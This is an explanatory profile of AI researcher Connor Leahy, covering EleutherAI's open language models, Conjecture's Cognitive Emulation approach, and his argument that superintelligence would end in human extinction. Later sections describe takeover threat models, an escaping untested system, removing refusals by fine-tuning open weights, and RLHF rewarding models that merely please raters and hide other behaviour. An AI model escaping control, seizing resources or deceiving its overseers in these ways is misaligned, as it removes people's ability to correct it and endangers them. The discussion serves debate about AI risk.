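# Connor Leahy: from open language models to a campaign against superintelligence

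## Why did Leahy build open language models, and why did Leahy turn against releasing the most capable ones?

Connor Leahy is a German-American artificial intelligence researcher who now campaigns against superintelligence, which he defines as AI more competent than all humans at all relevant cognitive tasks and able to act beyond human control. In July 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built some of the first large language models anyone could download. In March 2022 he co-founded Conjecture, a company that worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want. In March 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, he announced that he was joining ControlAI as its US Director. The nonprofit wants governments to prohibit superintelligence.

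A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given the opening of a sentence, it assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that could come next. It writes whole pages by picking one, adding it to the text, and repeating the step. Its predictions depend on millions or billions of numbers called weights, or parameters, which start out random. During training, software feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction with the word that follows, and adjusts each weight slightly to make the correct word more likely. Training reduces the loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct word. Leahy describes such systems as "grown" because no programmer writes grammar or facts into the weights by hand.

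Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model and modify it. The weights are also easy to copy, because 20 billion weights stored at two bytes each fit in a file of about 40 gigabytes.

Larger models can store more patterns, more text gives them more patterns to learn, and more computation allows more rounds of adjustment. Researchers found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as all three grow, a regularity they call a scaling law. The scaling hypothesis is the bolder claim that enlarging the same kind of network will keep producing new abilities, perhaps up to human level, without any fundamentally new idea.

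### The GPT-2 replica

In February 2019 the laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but released only a much smaller version. It said the full model could be used to automate spam, fake accounts and false news, and called its decision an experiment in how the field should handle risky publications. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the academic reaction as largely negative. Critics said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get media attention.

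Leahy, then an undergraduate in Germany, was also suspicious. In *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane uses interviews to reconstruct what followed. Leahy assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed, and the model's apparent danger made copying it more attractive. "It was much cooler to do something scary," he told Shevlane. OpenAI had published the structure of the network, which he reckoned was 80% of what he needed. He spent about 200 hours writing the code to read the data and train the model, though he had never worked with this type of network.

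Computing power was the harder part. Google lent Leahy specialised chips through a free research programme, but they had too little memory and he gave up. When the programme's staff asked for feedback, he mentioned what he had been trying to build, and they offered him a far larger machine. He valued the computation at around $43,000. A student who later replicated GPT-2 himself said Google had a commercial motive, because well-known models trained on its chips advertised them.

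In June 2019 Leahy announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish the weights on 1 July unless someone talked him out of it. He argued that people already had poor defences against misinformation, and that easy access to a text generator might push them to build better ones. By the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, and some of GPT-2's researchers. Clark described possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had published, drawing on Russian disinformation around the annexation of Crimea. Leahy conceded some points but still planned to release the weights.

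Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, then objected to the precedent that releasing the model would set, though he conceded that this particular release would do little harm. Later systems could be far more dangerous, and their builders would need a research culture in which a laboratory could delay publication without being ridiculed or punished commercially. OpenAI's caution was an early attempt to establish such a norm, and Leahy was about to become the famous example of someone breaking it.

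This persuaded him at once. Six days after the first essay he published a second, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, withdrawing the plan. He stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2 itself, but his concern now was that one day "someone will create something truly dangerous", and he wrote that researchers needed shared safety norms before then.

The replica turned out to be weaker than even the smallest GPT-2, a model with 117 million weights that OpenAI had already published. Rowan Zellers, who led a rival text-generation project called Grover, told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right but had used too little training data and probably missed some settings. Withholding the file therefore protected nobody, and Leahy agreed with a commenter that the gesture was symbolic. Another reader suspected that attention from prestigious people had influenced him as much as their reasoning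 had. But an hour with OpenAI's staff had not changed his decision, which is some evidence against this.

The norm did not last the year. In August two graduate students at Brown University published a replica that came close to the full GPT-2, and in September a team at Salesforce released a slightly larger model. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November, and one of its staff admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. OpenAI also reported that the feared wave of machine-written disinformation had not appeared. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) put the cost of training a model of that class at around $20.

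### EleutherAI and its models

In 2020 OpenAI unveiled GPT-3, which had much the same design as GPT-2 but 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many. It could also pick up a new task from a few examples typed into its prompt, which smaller models could barely do. EleutherAI's founders saw this as strong evidence for the scaling hypothesis. *Year One*, EleutherAI's jokey history of the group, describes them as holdouts in a field full of "scaling-deniers". Leahy acquired a similar reputation. At the start of The Jim Rutt Show's *Connor Leahy on Deep Learning*, the host recalls that someone on Twitter had recommended Leahy as "our deep learning absolutist". Leahy concluded that if human-level AI was going to resemble GPT-3, anyone who cared about its safety should already be studying models like GPT-3.

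The group began as a joke. Leahy, bored during the pandemic, suggested on a chat server that it would be fun to train a model of that size, and another member replied, "this but unironically". In July 2020 Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao set up their own server. They first called the group LibreAI and soon renamed it EleutherAI, from the Greek for liberty. Leahy still had access to Google's chips from his GPT-2 project, and the group trained its first models on them.

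| Release | Date | Size | People and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (training text) | Paper on 1 January 2021 | About 800 gigabytes | Many volunteers, over several months |
| GPT-Neo | 21 March 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights | Sid Black announced the release; Google chips |
| GPT-J-6B | June 2021 | 6 billion weights | Ben Wang released the weights; Google chips |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion weights | EleutherAI team; processors from the cloud company CoreWeave |

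The Pile came first because OpenAI had not released its own training data. Leahy described the dataset in a 2022 podcast interview, Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*. Volunteers filtered spam and web code out of a huge public scrape of the internet, then added curated collections, with a larger share of scientific and technical writing than other datasets. Leahy said the data was tedious to gather but obtainable. Engineering was harder because only a few dozen people in the world then knew how to train such models, and computation was the biggest bottleneck. CoreWeave helped by lending processors, and in return the group helped test and debug the company's hardware.

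The models were far smaller than GPT-3. GPT-J performed about as well as a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights, and GPT-NeoX-20B had roughly a ninth as many weights as the full GPT-3. They mattered because outsiders could examine their weights. *EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B release* described that model, the last of them, as the largest of its type with public weights at the time, to its developers' knowledge. Leahy started the group, brought the first hardware and acted as co-lead. Other people did much of the building, and GPT-J grew out of a separate codebase that Wang had developed.

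### The case for release

EleutherAI explained its reasons in *Why Release a Large Language Model*, a post from the group's first year. The first reason was research access. Some safety work, above all interpretability (the study of what a network computes internally), requires the weights, and some behaviour worth studying appears only in large models. GPT-3 had existed for some time without catastrophe, so the group was confident that models of this scale could not end the world, and it saw a chance to study them before more dangerous ones arrived. Leahy later called releasing a model an arbitrage opportunity, because training one is enormously expensive but using it is cheap, so one group could pay for the training once on behalf of many poorer researchers.

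EleutherAI also estimated that more than 99% of the harm from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper and revealed a method simple enough for any well-funded actor to follow. The group expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause nearly all the harm, and supposed that they would get the technology anyway. Finally, it dismissed withholding models as security through obscurity. It called language models a "Photoshop for text" and argued that society had dealt with Photoshop by learning about doctored images.

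The argument about damage is the most open to challenge, because it depends on who the dangerous actors are. *Publication decisions for large language models* estimates that if OpenAI had published its training code for GPT-3, EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B two months sooner, while Meta would have gained only two weeks on its own model of GPT-3's size. These are one author's estimates with wide margins, but it is plausible that publication most helps the groups with the fewest resources. A government planning a disinformation campaign gains little from a free model, but a small group without engineers or money may gain a great deal, and EleutherAI's post barely addresses such groups.

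The post also made an exception for models of unprecedented size, "say one quadrillion parameters". If the group ever had access to one, it would not release it, because no one could know what such a system might do. In 2022, Leahy told the Open Source Initiative that releasing everything had never been EleutherAI's position and that he strongly disagreed with related groups that held it. He compared the models of the day to electricity, which people were right not to ban, but said some later system might be more like a nuclear weapon. He also accepted that some downstream effects of EleutherAI's work "may not have been a good idea".

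### What changed

By then Leahy had left EleutherAI. He founded Conjecture partly because EleutherAI's volunteers could not sustain long and often dull safety research, so he did not leave in protest against openness. Over the following year he spoke more harshly about open models. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future* (2023), he rejected the common suggestion that people could simply switch off a dangerous AI. He said open models were already running on hobbyists' hardware around the world, and there would be no off switch. He recalled a visitor to his Discord server who, years before ChatGPT, had connected a downloaded model to his computer's command line and cheerfully reported that it was trying to install software.

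Leahy later objected to releasing the most capable models because nobody can recall published weights once people have copied them, and because anyone with a copy can fine-tune the model (train it a little further) until it stops refusing harmful requests. *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a summary of his interviews, lists both among his worries about powerful models. Both points are also widely accepted in the technical literature. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* observes that people can modify open models arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly. A company that keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet can at least correct or withdraw a model.

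Since June 2019, Leahy has fairly consistently judged whether to release a model by its likely effects and thought developers should hold some back. His assessment of the danger changed much more. In 2021 EleutherAI placed the danger at a quadrillion weights, some 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, a limit that ruled out nothing anyone could then build. Two years later Leahy was alarmed by AutoGPT, a program that ran GPT-4 in a loop so that it could set itself sub-goals and pursue them with tools such as web search. He thought the version he tried was too weak to be dangerous, but he expected systems of that type to end the world and believed only engineering work remained. GPT-4 was by any reasonable estimate far smaller than a quadrillion weights, so size had proved a poor guide to which models to hold back.

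He also changed his mind about whether anyone could stop the technology, a sharper break with EleutherAI's original case. In 2022 he told the Open Source Initiative that "Telling people not to do AI is hopeless", and that shutting it down was neither feasible nor desirable. In late 2024, in the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, he said that no private corporation should be building AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can) in the foreseeable future. He harshly criticized developers who say that others will build it if they do not, and said they should be begging governments to halt the race. EleutherAI had once made a similar argument for release, that withholding the technology was futile because others would obtain it anyway. EleutherAI's situation was different because it was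 well behind the leading companies, but the futility argument is much weaker for someone who believes that governments can stop everyone at once.

Even so, Leahy has not disowned the early models. According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, after GPT-J and GPT-NeoX were released, he defended them as useful to outside research and accepted that reasonable people could disagree about the risks. His official biography, ControlAI's *Connor Leahy*, still introduces him as the founder of the community that built the first open-source large language models.

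### The reply from defenders of open release

EleutherAI carried on without Leahy, became a nonprofit research institute in early 2023 and continued to publish models. Stella Biderman, one of its later leaders, told the US Senate that the decision to withhold GPT-3 had held back research on the capabilities, limitations and biases of such systems. Biderman's objection was practical, since outsiders cannot check a company's claims about a model they cannot examine. EleutherAI also makes the political argument that decisions about a promising and potentially dangerous technology should not rest with the employees of a few companies that develop it for profit. Leahy agrees with that premise, and told the Future of Life Institute that the choice to build AGI belongs to humanity, not to any developer. But EleutherAI concludes that more people need access to the models, while Leahy concludes that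 nobody should build the most powerful ones until the public has decided.

The institute is also working on technical safeguards that survive fine-tuning. If they worked, they would answer only one of Leahy's two objections, because a flaw discovered after release would remain in every copy. The work is at an early stage. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists 16 unsolved challenges and finds little research on safety tools made for open models.

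Perhaps the best reply comes from *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, which estimates that releasing the weights of models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly through a small chance of a much worse catastrophe. The author also thinks that most deaths from AI will probably come from much more powerful later systems, and that open models can lower that larger risk by speeding up safety research and alerting the public. On this view, a release could do serious harm and still be worthwhile. The conclusion depends on how much safety research gains from open weights, which is hard to measure. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers open a model in stages as they demonstrate its safety, but it found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a model is safe enough.

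Open models are now close behind closed ones. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe* put the performance gap at about 15%, and CFG's *Beyond the binary*, the web edition of the same proposal for staged release, describes open models catching up in only a few months. In late 2026 the best open models are still some months behind. Because the lag is so short, one company's restraint causes little delay. If it judges a new ability too dangerous to release, the makers of open models will soon have the same ability and face the same choice, and once any of them releases it, it can't be recalled.

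## What did Conjecture try to build, and why did it end?

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in London in March 2022, with Leahy as chief executive. Most of the early staff came from EleutherAI, and the company could pay them to do safety research full-time.

The founders decided to run Conjecture for profit. In its launch announcement, Conjecture (2022) argued that having products on the market would let it scale investment quickly. The backers it named included the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross; Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe; the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy; and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed later that year. Ian Hogarth's investment firm, Plural, also invested. By mid-2023, Conjecture had received about $10 million from venture capitalists.

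Conjecture had no product at the start. It said it might sell access to useful models, interpretability tools or subscription software, but would first spend a significant amount of time on research. It did not intend to advance AI capabilities, and did not think it would have to in order to make a profit. This was a large assumption, since its customers could also buy from companies that were racing to build more capable AI.

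### Early research and secrecy

In *Conjecture (org)*, Chin lists three initial directions: new ways of thinking about large language models, interpretability methods that work on large networks, and the history and philosophy of alignment.

The best-known result of the first was "Simulators", an essay that a researcher using the name janus published in September 2022. Alignment researchers had mostly pictured advanced AI as an agent, something that pursues a goal. Janus argued that a model trained only to predict text is closer to a simulator. Given the start of a conversation between a doctor and a patient, it continues both parts without sharing either one's aims. The characters may have goals even if the model has none, so researchers should study which characters a prompt produces and whether any of them behaves dangerously. This description is less accurate once a company trains the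 model further to complete tasks, because that training can turn it into an agent.

In their work on interpretability, Black and colleagues proposed what they called the polytope lens. Many networks consist of units that compute max(0, *z*), where *z* is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. For any input, some units are on and the others are off. While that pattern stays the same, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, *f*(*x*) = *Ax* + *b*, in which *A* and *b* depend only on the pattern. The inputs that share a pattern form a flat-sided region called a polytope. The researchers suggested describing a network by these regions, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things and so is a poor guide to what the network is doing. But *n* units allow up to 2*ⁿ* patterns, or about a billion for 30 units, so nobody could go through the regions of a large model one by one.

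Conjecture's staff also worked on the same problem using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few recognisable features. Many other groups later took up the method. In *Intellectual Progress in 2025* (2026), a former employee counts helping to start this "SAE boom" among the decade's achievements. Conjecture also ran Refine, an incubator for people with unusual ideas about alignment.

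Conjecture kept much of its work private because it worried that a discovery about how models work might help someone build a more powerful one. Its policy on infohazards, meaning true information that does harm when it spreads, sorted information into secret, private and public, and the default was not to publish. Staff reviewed every piece of work before sharing it outside the company. This differed sharply from EleutherAI's practice but was close to the norm that had persuaded Leahy to withhold his GPT-2 replica in 2019. Orthogonal, another alignment group, called the policy a sensible precedent. The policy also made Conjecture hard to assess, since outsiders could not tell whether it published little because it was keeping good research private or because it had little to publish.

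Marking the company's second anniversary, Leahy (2024) wrote in *Conjecture* that most of what it had tried had not worked, and described "many months of dead ends" before it settled on one approach. He listed interpretability and simulators among the ideas it had explored. His assessment may be too harsh on the interpretability work, which others found useful, but he was judging it by whether it led to AI that people can control.

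### Cognitive Emulation

Conjecture settled on an approach called Cognitive Emulation, or CoEm, which it announced in February 2023. CoEm rests on a distinction between control and alignment. Leahy defined a controllable system as one that does exactly what its user tells it, and whose abilities and limits people know. An aligned system wants what its user wants. If someone tells a controllable system to delete a folder that holds the only copy of their thesis, it deletes the folder, while an aligned system would realise that this was probably a mistake. Leahy thought nobody had solved alignment, so Conjecture worked on control as an easier part of the problem.

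Control requires boundedness, meaning that people understand a system's limits before they use it. Ordinary language models lack this property. Users were still finding new abilities in GPT-3 long after its release, and scaling laws predict a model's average loss but not which tasks it will be able to do. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model without knowing it.

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* proposed to achieve boundedness by building only systems that reason in human-like steps. They should be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Each step could run on a neural network or conventional code, without simulating a brain, as long as it produced what a person's reasoning would produce and did nothing else unnoticed. The company used "Magic" to mean any computation that works for reasons nobody understands. It accepted that some Magic would remain,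 but wanted developers to use as little as possible and record where it was. It compared this with the programming language Rust, which normally prevents certain memory errors and makes programmers mark any code without that protection as "unsafe".

Under the proposal's test, CoEm systems should be able to replace the people in any arrangement without drastically changing how it behaves. Laws and workplaces already keep people's mistakes within tolerable limits, and they would do the same for machines with human abilities and failings. Conjecture hoped that researchers could then use these systems to speed up alignment work before anyone deployed an AGI.

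Leahy later said that Conjecture would split a task into simple building blocks, combine language models with ordinary software so that each block ran "with perfect accuracy", and then join the blocks. He conceded that the resulting system might write worse poetry than GPT-4, but said that if a user gave it ten simple tasks, it would do all ten in order every time.

The demand for perfect accuracy arises because errors compound. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and failures are independent, a chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. With steps that are 99% reliable, a ten-step chain works 90% of the time, and a hundred-step chain only 37%. Splitting up a task makes errors easier to find, but it doesn't by itself make the whole system more reliable. The blocks have to be almost flawless, or something has to catch their errors. Leahy reported no test results showing that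 Conjecture's blocks were that reliable.

### A worked example

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a drug prevents strokes. Across three trials, 1,000 people received the drug and another 1,000 received a placebo. In the drug group 40 people had strokes, compared with 50 in the placebo group, so the drug cut strokes by 20%.

The doctor first asks a single large language model and gets the answer that the drug cuts strokes by 71%. The doctor can follow any references and ask for an explanation, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe the computation that produced the number. The weights don't help either, because nobody can read billions of them as an argument.

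A CoEm system would divide the work. One component would turn the question into search terms, and another would collect the trials. A third would copy the number of patients and strokes from each paper, along with the sentence each figure came from. Ordinary code would add up the figures and calculate the percentage, and a last component would write the answer. If this system also reported 71%, the doctor could go back through the record. The code would be correct, but the entry for the smallest trial would show 100 strokes among 200 people on placebo, where the sentence copied beside it had 10. After the doctor corrected the entry, the code would give 20%.

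The example also shows the limits of inspection. The component that misread the paper is a language model, so the doctor can see that it made a mistake but not why, or whether it will repeat it. If the search component had missed a fourth trial, every later step would still look correct.

### The 2024 roadmap

In December 2024 the company broadened the idea into what it called cognitive software. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) defined this as software for tasks that someone could write on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern. They thought people should build it as carefully as good engineers build other software.

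They illustrated the problem with a former Oracle employee's account of the company's database. The program had millions of lines of code that nobody fully understood, and each change broke thousands of automatic tests, so engineers had to fix the failures one by one. Leahy and Alfour considered AI development worse because Oracle's engineers could at least test parts of the program separately, whereas nobody knows how to isolate and test parts of a neural network in that way. In most engineering, people who don't understand what they are building soon get stuck, but AI developers can make a model more capable by adding data and computation without understanding it any better.

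| Phase | Aim | Position in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure | Make small AI programs easy to write and run | Tactics, a platform open to the public |
| 2. Programming language | Build language models into the language itself | CTAC, an early proof of concept |
| 3. Horizontal scaling | Handle more kinds of task without losing oversight | Some debugging tools, for internal use only |
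| 4. Vertical scaling | Teach a model harder skills while tracking what it learns | Speculative research on fine-tuning |
| 5. Cognitive Emulation | Write programs that reason in human-like steps | Long-term goal, with some work done |

The third phase drew on Voyager, a research system in which GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft by writing short programs. Each program performs one skill, such as crafting a chest, and later programs can reuse it. The system gains abilities by adding code that people can read, without changing the neural network. Leahy and Alfour wanted people to check such code before it runs, monitor it while it runs so that they can pause it, and review a record of what it did afterwards. They also pointed out that Voyager's collection quickly deteriorated, as sensible skills were joined by programs with names like "mineFiveCoalOresV2.js". Many overlapping programs may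 be nearly as hard to understand as a neural network, even if people can read each one.

Some knowledge, such as a writing style or a large body of facts, does not fit into short programs. In the fourth phase, Conjecture imagined using an "Empty Language Model" for such knowledge, trained on patterns of language and reasoning but no facts. Developers would add facts one at a time and check what the model inferred from each. Conjecture could not afford to train one. It is also unclear whether anyone could separate patterns from facts so cleanly, since a model learns both from the same sentences.

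### Objections to Cognitive Emulation

Readers raised most of the main objections within weeks of the 2023 proposal. Several complained that it listed desirable properties without saying how to achieve them. One called it "a wish", and others asked for a concrete line of research. Conjecture had withheld the technical details because other companies were racing to build powerful AI. The roadmap later supplied some of them, but the hardest steps were still speculative.

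One commenter raised a more basic objection, that a system made of several components is not automatically easier to interpret, and developers have to show that it is for each design. In the stroke example, the system's arithmetic is transparent but its reading is opaque. Another commenter, a chess player, doubted that human thought is much more transparent. Good players calculate a few moves ahead, but they mostly rely on an intuition for promising positions that they cannot explain. If so, a faithful emulation of human reasoning would also contain a lot of Magic. Conjecture had already conceded that human intuition is poorly understood and that some Magic was unavoidable, but it never showed how little Magic a useful system could work with.

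Others questioned whether a human-like system would be safe. Software can run faster than a brain, and people can make many copies of it, so a thousand human-level systems working day and night might together do things no person could. The proposal relied on long experience with ordinary people in ordinary conditions, which does not include anything like this.

Many readers also expected CoEm to lose to its competitors. Researchers had tried for decades to build AI from explicit reasoning steps, and deep learning overtook them. Conjecture admitted that its route to AGI was slower. It even drew the comparison with chess itself, where Deep Blue needed a great deal of custom human work and AlphaZero, which taught itself, was simpler and far stronger. Leahy answered that businesses want reliability more than brilliance. By early 2024 Conjecture was working with its first enterprise customers,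 which suggests some demand but doesn't show that a CoEm company could keep up with the largest laboratories.

Leahy conceded the objection about misuse. According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, he warned that people could remove a bounded tool's limits or put it inside an open-ended loop. AutoGPT had put GPT-4 in such a loop. Each step might stay within its limits while the whole system pursued a goal that nobody had checked. Conjecture likewise described CoEm as a way to make a good outcome possible if users were careful, but not as protection against malicious or careless users.

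### The 2023 critique

In June 2023, anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture on the Effective Altruism Forum, after sending the company a draft for comment. Conjecture recruited heavily from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. The critics advised alignment researchers not to join the company and said it should stop hiring junior staff.

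Conjecture's critics thought its investors cared mainly about profit, and reported complaints about how the company dealt with funders. An experienced safety researcher recalled Leahy saying that he would tell investors the company was very interested in making products, though its main focus was safety. One reader objected that the critics had not spoken to the investors, and said that people who had worked at Conjecture described them differently. All of these accounts are second-hand. Conjecture's launch announcement had said that it planned to sell products and intended to spend significant time on research first, so investors who read it had some notice of both.

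Critics also faulted Conjecture's published research. A reader who regarded Leahy as a colleague agreed that only a few pieces, including the one on the polytope lens, had met the expected standard. The secrecy policy, the usual troubles of a new company or the difficulty of the subject might have been the reason. The reader was not convinced by the critics' attack on Leahy's character and trustworthiness. Another researcher, who had never worked at Conjecture, found parts of the critique outdated or unfair and thought that advice as drastic as a hiring freeze needed much stronger evidence. This researcher also argued that it was reasonable for people who believed in CoEm to work on it there.

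The following year, Leahy said that most of the company's attempts had failed, which broadly supports the complaint about research. But this does not show that the alternative was better, since few alignment groups could claim to have solved much by then.

### The end of the company

The roadmap began with Tactics and ended in AI that reasons like a person. In the two weeks after publishing it, Conjecture released tutorials on using the platform to make a simple text game and a copy of the web game Infinite Craft. The tutorials were a sensible way to attract programmers, but they had little to do with controlling AGI. Conjecture then had about 20 people and could only partly afford its research programme.

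In 2025 Conjecture turned further towards products, and in March 2026 Leahy announced in a retrospective that the project was ending. *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, which summarises the retrospective, links the change of direction to limited funding and commercial competition. The founders had chosen a for-profit company because it could raise money quickly, and products were supposed to pay for safety research. Instead, the need for income changed the direction of the research, much as the 2023 critics had feared.

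By then the company had built language models, the Tactics platform, an early version of CTAC and some internal debugging tools. It had not demonstrated a general-purpose CoEm system whose limits people could state in advance, or building blocks accurate enough to combine for long, difficult tasks. The closure is weak evidence that such a system is impossible, because Conjecture had far less money than its competitors. It is better evidence for the objection that bounded AI would struggle in an open market, at least while customers can buy more capable unbounded systems.

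Leahy also gave a reason largely unrelated to Conjecture's finances. He had come to think that technical progress was not enough without trustworthy institutions to govern it, and that technology had far outpaced society's ability to manage it. He still wanted technology to help people flourish, but he now saw government decisions as the way to influence AI's direction, and he left to work on them at ControlAI.

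## Why does Leahy expect superintelligence to end in human extinction?

Leahy campaigns for a ban on superintelligence because he expects it to kill everyone. Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, in *The Compendium* (2024), made the fullest case for this view, in a document for readers with no technical background. The other three authors were Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi. Leahy later gave shorter versions to two Canadian parliamentary committees, and his testimony appears in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2025) and the Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications' *Evidence* (2026). Put together, the argument has five steps:

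1. Developers grow AI systems by training them, and do not design their behaviour.
2. Developers therefore do not understand how these systems work, and cannot show in advance that one is safe.
3. AI companies are automating AI research. Once AI can do everything a person can do on a computer, it can also improve AI, so AGI will quickly become superintelligence.
4. Superintelligent systems that nobody controls will outcompete people in science, business, persuasion, politics and war, and will therefore decide the future.
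5. They will use the world's resources for ends of their own, and humanity will die out.

Someone who gave each of the five steps an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole argument a 33% chance (0.8⁵). That person could doubt every step a little and still find the danger intolerable.

### From training to superintelligence

Hardly anyone disputes that developers grow AI. *Can Humanity Survive AI* quotes Leahy comparing the work to "poking something in a Petri dish". People disagree more about how much the developers' ignorance matters. Leahy told both committees that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had put researchers' understanding of these systems at perhaps 3%, and that he himself considered this somewhat too high. Neither man explained what 100% would mean, so the figure is best read as "very little".

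Leahy thinks people cannot use superintelligence safely before they understand it, though they have often done so with other things. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could observe what it did to patients. Testing a finished superintelligence would mean running a system that might escape. Nuclear engineers must convince a regulator that a reactor design is safe before anyone builds it, and Leahy told the Senate committee that nobody knows how to write such a safety case for superintelligence. At the December hearing, the Conjecture witnesses (Leahy and Alfour) added that developers might not recognise the first superintelligent system until it was too late, because abilities can surface long after training.

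AI research is being automated much as Leahy described. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research. It is less clear how quickly this leads to superintelligence. Experiments take time and need scarce chips. If waiting for experiments takes up half of a project, even infinitely fast researchers would only double its speed. An AI that also chose better experiments would speed it up further. *The Compendium*'s summary asserts a rapid jump from AGI to superintelligence but doesn't estimate how long it would take.

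### Many competing systems

Senator Donna Dasko asked Leahy what would motivate such a system, since it would not want wealth, prestige or happiness. "The true answer is we don't know," Leahy replied. He expected "millions and billions of AIs competing with each other" rather than one machine seizing control. People would release these AIs with many different tasks, and the AIs would compete for resources and for political and military power. He thought this chaos would produce forces whose goals might be very simple or very hard to understand.

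This argument does not require any AI to hate people or plan to rule them. Suppose firms run entirely by AI start with 1% of an economy and grow by 50% a year, while the rest of the economy grows by 2%. After 12 years the AI firms would make up more than half of the economy, even if none of them had aimed to dominate it. Leahy expects something similar in politics. Intelligence officers are expensive to train, but an AI that could manipulate people as well as the best of them could be copied a million times, and a separate copy could target each voter with promises, threats and fake media.

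Leahy also believes intelligence is very powerful. In the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on AI Progress, Chimps, Memes, and Markets* (2023), he said that a vastly intelligent alien could extract "arbitrary amounts of money from the market". This is an exaggeration, since other traders have limited money and would stop trading with someone who always won. But an AI would need only a lasting advantage to outcompete people.

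Rivals can also restrain one another. Governments and companies might use AIs they control to stop the ones they don't, and Senator Todd Lewis asked whether anyone was working on this. Leahy said there were "many press releases claiming so" but no adequate effort for anything smarter than humans. That is a fair description of current work, but it doesn't rule out such a defence. The possibility is harder to dismiss if there are many AIs, as Leahy expects, than if a single system takes over.

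### From losing control to extinction

The step from losing control to extinction has the least support. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 184 Connor Leahy Transcript* (2025), Leahy said that if a more intelligent species wanted our resources, he expected it to win. Leahy and colleagues compared superintelligence to humans, who have driven many species extinct without malice. People wanted the land, and the animals living on it could not stop them. Energy and materials help with almost any goal, so an AI that did not care about people might take what people need to live.

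The comparison can also support a milder conclusion, because people have left many species alive and protect a few. *The Compendium* (2025), a podcast episode with Leahy and Alfour about the document, presents the danger as "intelligence domination", in which AI subordinates people as people dominate less intelligent animals. That would be a catastrophe, but to show that it would end in extinction, Leahy also has to show that the systems would try to take nearly everything and would place almost no value on keeping people alive.

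When *The Compendium* came out, the main complaint was that it lacked a detailed argument that godlike AI would cause extinction. One reader thought it a good overview but found only the analogy with a smarter species. The authors replied that several people had told them the same, technical readers much more often than others, and that they were working on it. Readers also found two mistakes in the numbers, neither of which affects the argument. It had compared the cost of training the full GPT-2 in 2019 with the cost of training its smallest version today, and had understated the electricity that large data centres use. The authors accepted the first correction and promised to check the second. When another reader objected to the prologue's hostile tone, the authors said it was deliberate.

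Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, accepts that AI may become more powerful than people. He has suggested giving it something like a maternal instinct, so that it would want to look after people and they could survive losing control of it. Leahy told the Senate committee that he does not see how anyone could create such an instinct soon, because scientists understand human emotions even less than they understand AI.

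### The debt to Yudkowsky

Much of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the book's companion website, they say they expect a superintelligence to consume the Earth's resources in pursuit of some end and wipe out humanity in the process. They concede that survival is technically possible, much as someone who drinks poison might be saved by a miracle cure.

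On the podcast The Inside View in 2022, Leahy first said that, unlike Yudkowsky, he thought alignment could be solved. He then corrected himself, saying that Yudkowsky also thought it could be solved, but not in time, and Leahy mostly agreed. With a hundred years, he said, "we would totally solve this." Four years later he told the Canadian senators that generations of the greatest scientists could make a lot of progress.

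Leahy differs more from Yudkowsky and Soares in how he pictures the disaster. They write about an AI with a goal, whereas he expects many competing systems. He also learned about AI differently, and said in 2022 that most of his knowledge came from building and closely studying EleutherAI's models.

### Why Leahy thinks present methods fall short

Developers mostly shape a model's behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to give each answer a score *r*, so that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). If A scores two points higher than B, people prefer A 88% of the time. The developer then adjusts the language model to write answers that score highly.

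Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) scores a model only on its answers. An honest model and one that has only learned what raters like get the same score if they write the same sentence, so training doesn't favor the honest one. Leahy has compared RLHF to a smiling mask on an alien mind. The model behaves well in conversations similar to those it was trained on, but an unusual prompt can bring out behavior that the training had hidden.

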